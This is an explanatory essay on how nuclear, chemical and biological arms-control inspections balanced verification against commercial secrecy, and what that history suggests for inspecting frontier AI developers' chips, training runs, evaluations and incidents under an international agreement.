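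If inspectors leak a better training method, the developer that spent years on it loses its lead to competitors that did none of the work, but without inspections, developers that cheat gain on those that obey. Governments had little experience of this problem before the 1990s. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, reports that arms control treaties had rarely affected private industry and lists inspections of missile factories among the few exceptions.

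### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed to take dangerous nuclear work away from countries and companies. That spring, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written by a State Department committee, had argued that inspectors could not reliably police rival national industries that were all making material for bombs. It recommended that an international authority control uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. An enrichment plant owned by anyone else would then be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to work out what its owner intended. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research.

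Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union would have had to give up its own programme and admit inspectors. According to a study cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of what AI researchers have learned from nuclear history, the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The study also argues that rivals will not consider a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead.

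Some AI researchers have revived the idea of international control. If a single international laboratory owned every frontier model, companies would have no frontier secrets to protect from inspectors, but they would no longer compete at the frontier. Inspectors would still have to search for secret laboratories. If American developers kept their models until the international laboratory opened, China could make the same complaint that the Soviet Union did.

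### Nuclear accounting

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, left companies and national utilities in charge of their plants. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful use. These checks are called safeguards.

The main safeguard is material accounting, which works like an audit of a warehouse:

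material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should have 520 kg. If inspectors measure 517 kg, they have to explain a gap of 3 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Between visits, it relies on seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved the material.

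Accounting for nuclear material works less well at a very large plant. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the error could be 80 kg, enough for ten bombs.

This method protects trade secrets fairly well because inspectors mostly need to know how much material a plant has, and much less about how it works. The standard safeguards agreement also requires the IAEA to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites this clause as a precedent for AI. Inspectors normally go only to agreed points in a plant, and a government can refuse a particular inspector.

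Centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium, were a harder case. A centrifuge's design is a valuable commercial secret, and it could also help another country build a bomb. In the early 1980s the governments and companies involved agreed that inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls a few times a year at about two hours' notice. They look for changes to the pipework that would let the plant make weapons-grade uranium, and they do not need to study the centrifuges to do this.

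The treaty exempts from inspection the five countries that already had nuclear weapons, so West German and Japanese companies feared that inspections would burden them but not their American and British rivals. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civil plants to the IAEA, and Britain made a similar offer. The offers reduced these complaints, although the IAEA has inspected only a few of the plants.

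### The complaint about nuclear suppliers

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on conditions for selling nuclear technology.

Many developing countries consider this unfair. The treaty commits its members to the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology, yet a group made up largely of countries that already have nuclear industries decides what others may buy. A country that cannot buy enrichment technology has to develop its own or depend on foreign fuel, possibly from the companies it hoped to compete with.

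India's 1974 nuclear test shows why suppliers want conditions on exports. But in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main condition, that a buyer must accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, even though India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The exemption made the rules look more political than protective. An AI agreement would face a similar complaint if its leading members both controlled chip exports and decided which countries had passed inspection.

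Nuclear accounting can also miss undeclared activity, a gap that matters for AI. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme while the IAEA was regularly confirming the country's declared material. The agency responded in 1997 with a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples. A government that accepts this agreement can still restrict what inspectors see in order to protect commercial secrets.

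### Which chemical plants inspectors visit

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the closest precedent for inspecting private AI developers. Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses, for instance in plastics and inks, so the treaty could not ban them outright. It sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and adds a category for other organic chemicals that companies make in large amounts.

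| Category | Typical chemicals | A plant declares its activity above | Inspectors may visit routinely above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Nerve and blister agents, with very few peaceful uses | 100 g a year | 100 g a year |
| Schedule 2 | Ingredients and some toxic chemicals with limited commercial use | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry often makes in large quantities | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
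| Other organic chemicals | Chemicals on none of the lists | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The Schedule 1 figures apply to ordinary production facilities, and a country may hold no more than a tonne of these chemicals in total. A Schedule 2 plant can handle ten times the declaration amount before inspectors may visit, according to *Thresholds*, a page from NACWC, India's authority for the treaty. A small firm may therefore have to file declarations but never be inspected. In the United States, companies that only report imports or exports face no inspection, and the government adds their figures to a national total without naming them, according to guidance from BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau.

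The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. According to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), it completed 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, 130 of them at plants making chemicals not on any of the lists. It planned 210 for 2026 but warned that travel costs and poor security might prevent some of them.

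Inspectors visit few companies in a given year. In Britain, 66 organisations declared that they had made unlisted organic chemicals, and inspectors visited three such sites in 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). They also visited two defence facilities, and none of the five inspections left an unresolved issue.

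### Managed access

Inspectors at a chemical plant have to answer a narrow question, such as whether a reactor makes an ingredient for nerve gas. Under managed access, the company can protect its secrets by covering equipment, logging off computers and putting away papers, as long as the inspectors can still answer that question. If the company refuses to open a room, its government has to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors another way.

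A pesticide maker with a secret catalyst inside a vessel could keep the vessel covered, let inspectors sample what comes out, and show them purchase records with the customers' names hidden. The inspectors' equipment can also run in a restricted mode that compares a sample with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty and reports only the matches.

A site can also let inspectors choose some rooms at random instead of showing them all. If 2 of 20 rooms contain something illegal, inspectors who choose 5 have a 45% chance of opening at least one of them, and those who choose 10 have a 76% chance. The company reveals less by opening fewer rooms, but inspectors are more likely to miss a violation.

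The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* limits what inspectors may collect and share. They may request only the information they need and may not record unrelated information they happen to see. They sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave the job, and they may not pass what they learn to any government or company. Particularly sensitive plans can stay locked up at the plant.

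The annex is weaker on compensation. The head of the OPCW can punish an employee who leaks a secret and, in serious cases, waive the employee's legal immunity. But the organisation itself is not liable, so a company whose valuable process was leaked could not recover its losses from the OPCW.

The OPCW is also a target for spies. In the roughly five months to March 2026, it blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails and one advanced malware campaign. It warned that a successful attack of that kind could expose confidential information or take control of its systems. Secrets that inspectors never collect cannot be stolen in such attacks, which is a strong argument for the rule that they collect as little as possible.

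These inspections have not stopped governments from hiding weapons. The OPCW says Syria's former government concealed the extent of its chemical programme and more than 100 places may have been involved. By March 2026 its staff had resolved only 7 of 26 outstanding questions about Syria's declarations. Visits to declared factories make them harder to misuse but reveal little about undeclared ones.

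### Why the bioweapons protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol, or additional agreement, to strengthen it. The draft included annual declarations, investigations of suspected violations, and routine visits to declared sites.

The United States would have had to accept inspections of its own laboratories to inspect those in Russia or Iran, the Nuclear Threat Initiative explains. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, a joint article by Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues (2000), brought together drug industry representatives and arms control scientists. Both groups supported declarations and investigations of suspected violations, but industry opposed routine visits because it thought the risk to its secrets and reputation outweighed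 their value.

A drug company can lose much more from one inspection than most chemical companies can. According to the article, a 1999 American bill recognised that a single strain of bacteria can represent a large part of a company's investment, and that losing it during an inspection could cost billions of dollars. The two groups agreed on managed access and wanted the site's managers to decide what inspectors could see, because only the managers know which details are valuable.

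That arrangement also lets a violator hide evidence. The Cato Institute's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* argues that a government making biological weapons would declare the relevant rooms and papers confidential. Managed access reduces this danger only if inspectors can insist on another way to answer their question, and if a refusal has consequences.

On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft biological weapons protocol. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, gave commercial secrecy as one reason in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He said inspectors could infer a company's market and likely profits from its production capacity, and that even the layout of its equipment could reveal how the company operated efficiently. If the company covered too much of the equipment, a competitor or hostile government might accuse it of hiding weapons.

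Mahley's larger objection was that inspections would not catch violators. The ingredients for chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognisable plants, but the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant biological sites. If a country had 20,000 sites and received 200 visits a year, inspectors would take a century to see them all. In the *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he said that drug industry lobbying had not decided the matter and that the United States had considered the convention unverifiable since 1991.

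The protocol might have failed anyway. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, blames several other disputes. Russia wanted definitions and permitted quantities of germs that Ward thinks would have helped conceal illegal work. Iran, China, India and Pakistan led demands to loosen or abolish export controls, which many developing countries considered discriminatory. Western governments also disagreed about how much to inspect. Ward had been deputy head of the American delegation until a few months before the rejection, so he had an interest in spreading the blame, but he cites the other countries' own proposals. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, instead criticized the American decision to reject the protocol, calling it "a huge mistake".

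Commercial secrecy was therefore an obstacle, but probably not the decisive one. The United States had accepted a similar risk for its chemical industry, where it expected inspections to work. It was much less willing to risk companies' secrets for visits it thought would find nothing. Countries without a large drug industry had less reason to protect such secrets. Mahley quoted one delegation that wanted to remove protection for commercial secrets from the text because only "a few advanced countries" needed it. Most countries would likewise have less reason to protect companies' secrets in negotiations over frontier AI.

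### The latest talks on biological weapons

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group whose topics include compliance and verification. The group decides by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that most countries broadly support the group's draft report, but Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. In August, the United States questioned wording about legally binding measures.

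By the end of that session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, either formally or in informal talks, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The agreement is provisional, because no country has to keep to any part if the whole report fails. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador, warned that the process "risks imploding" without a deal. The last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026.

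If the talks succeed, the report would recommend one body to review new science and another to promote cooperation, and it would set topics for further talks on verification. It would not create an inspection system. Negotiators drafted rules for visiting laboratories more than 25 years ago, and they are still discussing what verification should cover.

### What inspectors could check in AI

*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues that there is no political will to create anything as elaborate as the IAEA for AI. It also notes that nuclear energy depends on specific materials that are unevenly distributed. Software needs no such materials, but frontier training needs thousands of advanced chips, which makes it easier to find than a small biology laboratory.

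Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale uses of chips. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The three technical methods are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Baker and colleagues think governments could start using the first three with little preparation, though nobody knows how many violations they would catch. Developers could probably get around the technical methods until researchers solve several problems.

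The table applies these methods to four things that a treaty might cover.

| What inspectors check | Methods available now | What remains unproven | What inspectors might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Site visits, counts and sales records | Tamper-proof devices that reliably show how a chip is used | The developer's total computing power and its room to grow |
| Large training runs | Records, interviews and whistleblowers | Sensors, data taps and chip logs that a developer cannot fool | The size and timing of the next model, and perhaps its code and data |
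| Test results | Outside evaluators question the model themselves | Proof that customers get the same model, without revealing its weights | New abilities before launch, and weaknesses in the safeguards |
| Serious incidents | Company reports and staff interviews | A reliable way to find incidents that nobody reports | Security flaws and customers' names |

Confidentiality rules would protect customers as well as the inspected company. If developers learned each other's training schedules from an inspector, they could coordinate their releases without communicating directly.

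Inspectors could adapt material accounting to chips. They would estimate how much computing a data centre could have done, subtract the work that the developer declared, and ask about the rest. For example, 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed for 90 days perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. As at the plutonium plant, even a small percentage error in such a large total can matter. If the inspectors' estimate could be wrong by 5%, the developer could hide 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, about three quarters of what GPT-4 took to train.

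Even perfect accounts would cover only the data centres that inspectors knew about. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden chips as a separate task, and experience with Iraq and Syria suggests it may be the harder one. Satellite images and chip sales records would help, because a large data centre needs a lot of power and equipment.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, agree that many of the best technical methods are not yet feasible. They argue that governments can often make up for this with more access, such as physical inspections of data centres. That could make an agreement possible sooner, but developers would have to reveal more until the technology improved.

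### Why model weights are harder to protect

A competitor that steals a chemical process still has to build a plant, buy ingredients and train workers, whereas stolen model weights are a finished product. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. The thief needs computers to run the model but avoids the cost of training it, and can also remove its safeguards.

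Training methods are easier to leak through an inspection than model weights. An engineer who inspects a rival and reads that it got better results by changing the order of its training data can remember the idea without copying a file. A secrecy agreement forbids the engineer from telling anyone, but the engineer still knows the idea. A small developer may depend on one such idea, much as a biotechnology company may depend on one strain.

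Managed access also works less well when inspectors need to see the secret to verify compliance. Inspectors can test a chemical for nerve gas without seeing the catalyst used to make it. But to confirm how a developer trained a model, they may have to examine the code, data and intermediate copies of the model, which the developer wants to keep secret. The draft superintelligence treaty would give its inspectors access to all three, with protections against copying.

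Inspectors' loyalties matter more when the two leading countries are rivals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require its technical body to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. This would help each government trust the results, but is nearly the opposite of the OPCW's rule. A developer would have good reason to fear that its methods would reach a foreign competitor.

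AI secrets lose their value faster than chemical ones. A training method may be worth little after two years, while a chemical process can stay valuable for decades. An inspector who waited a year before reading training code would therefore expose much less of value. That delay would suit an audit of past conduct, but the inspection would come too late to stop a dangerous model.

### Checking a training run without reading it

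Researchers hope to build an AI version of the restricted chemical test, one that answers the treaty's question and reveals nothing else. One proposal would work roughly like this:

1. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals. It gives inspectors a short code calculated from each copy, which does not reveal the copy but would no longer match if anyone changed it.
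2. After training, inspectors choose some of the intervals at random.
3. A small group of computers that both sides have examined and secured repeats those parts of the training, using the developer's code and data.
4. The computers report only whether the results match.

If the developer had falsified 5% of a large number of intervals, inspectors who checked 60 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one falsified interval. Nobody outside the company would need to see the weights.

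The proposal is not ready to use. Computers do not always produce exactly the same result twice, so inspectors would have to distinguish small differences from cheating. A developer might also design code or data to pass the test dishonestly. Baker and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes testing for that kind of deception and building computers that both sides can trust.

The risk to secrets depends heavily on what a treaty requires. An evaluator can test whether a model helps with biological weapons by questioning it on the developer's own computers, without a copy of the weights. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors need detailed records of how the developer used its chips. To enforce a ban on research into better training methods, they may have to read the research itself. Commercial secrecy is therefore a fairly weak objection to common tests but a strong one to limits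 on training and research, at least while the inspectors work for a rival government or share everything with it.
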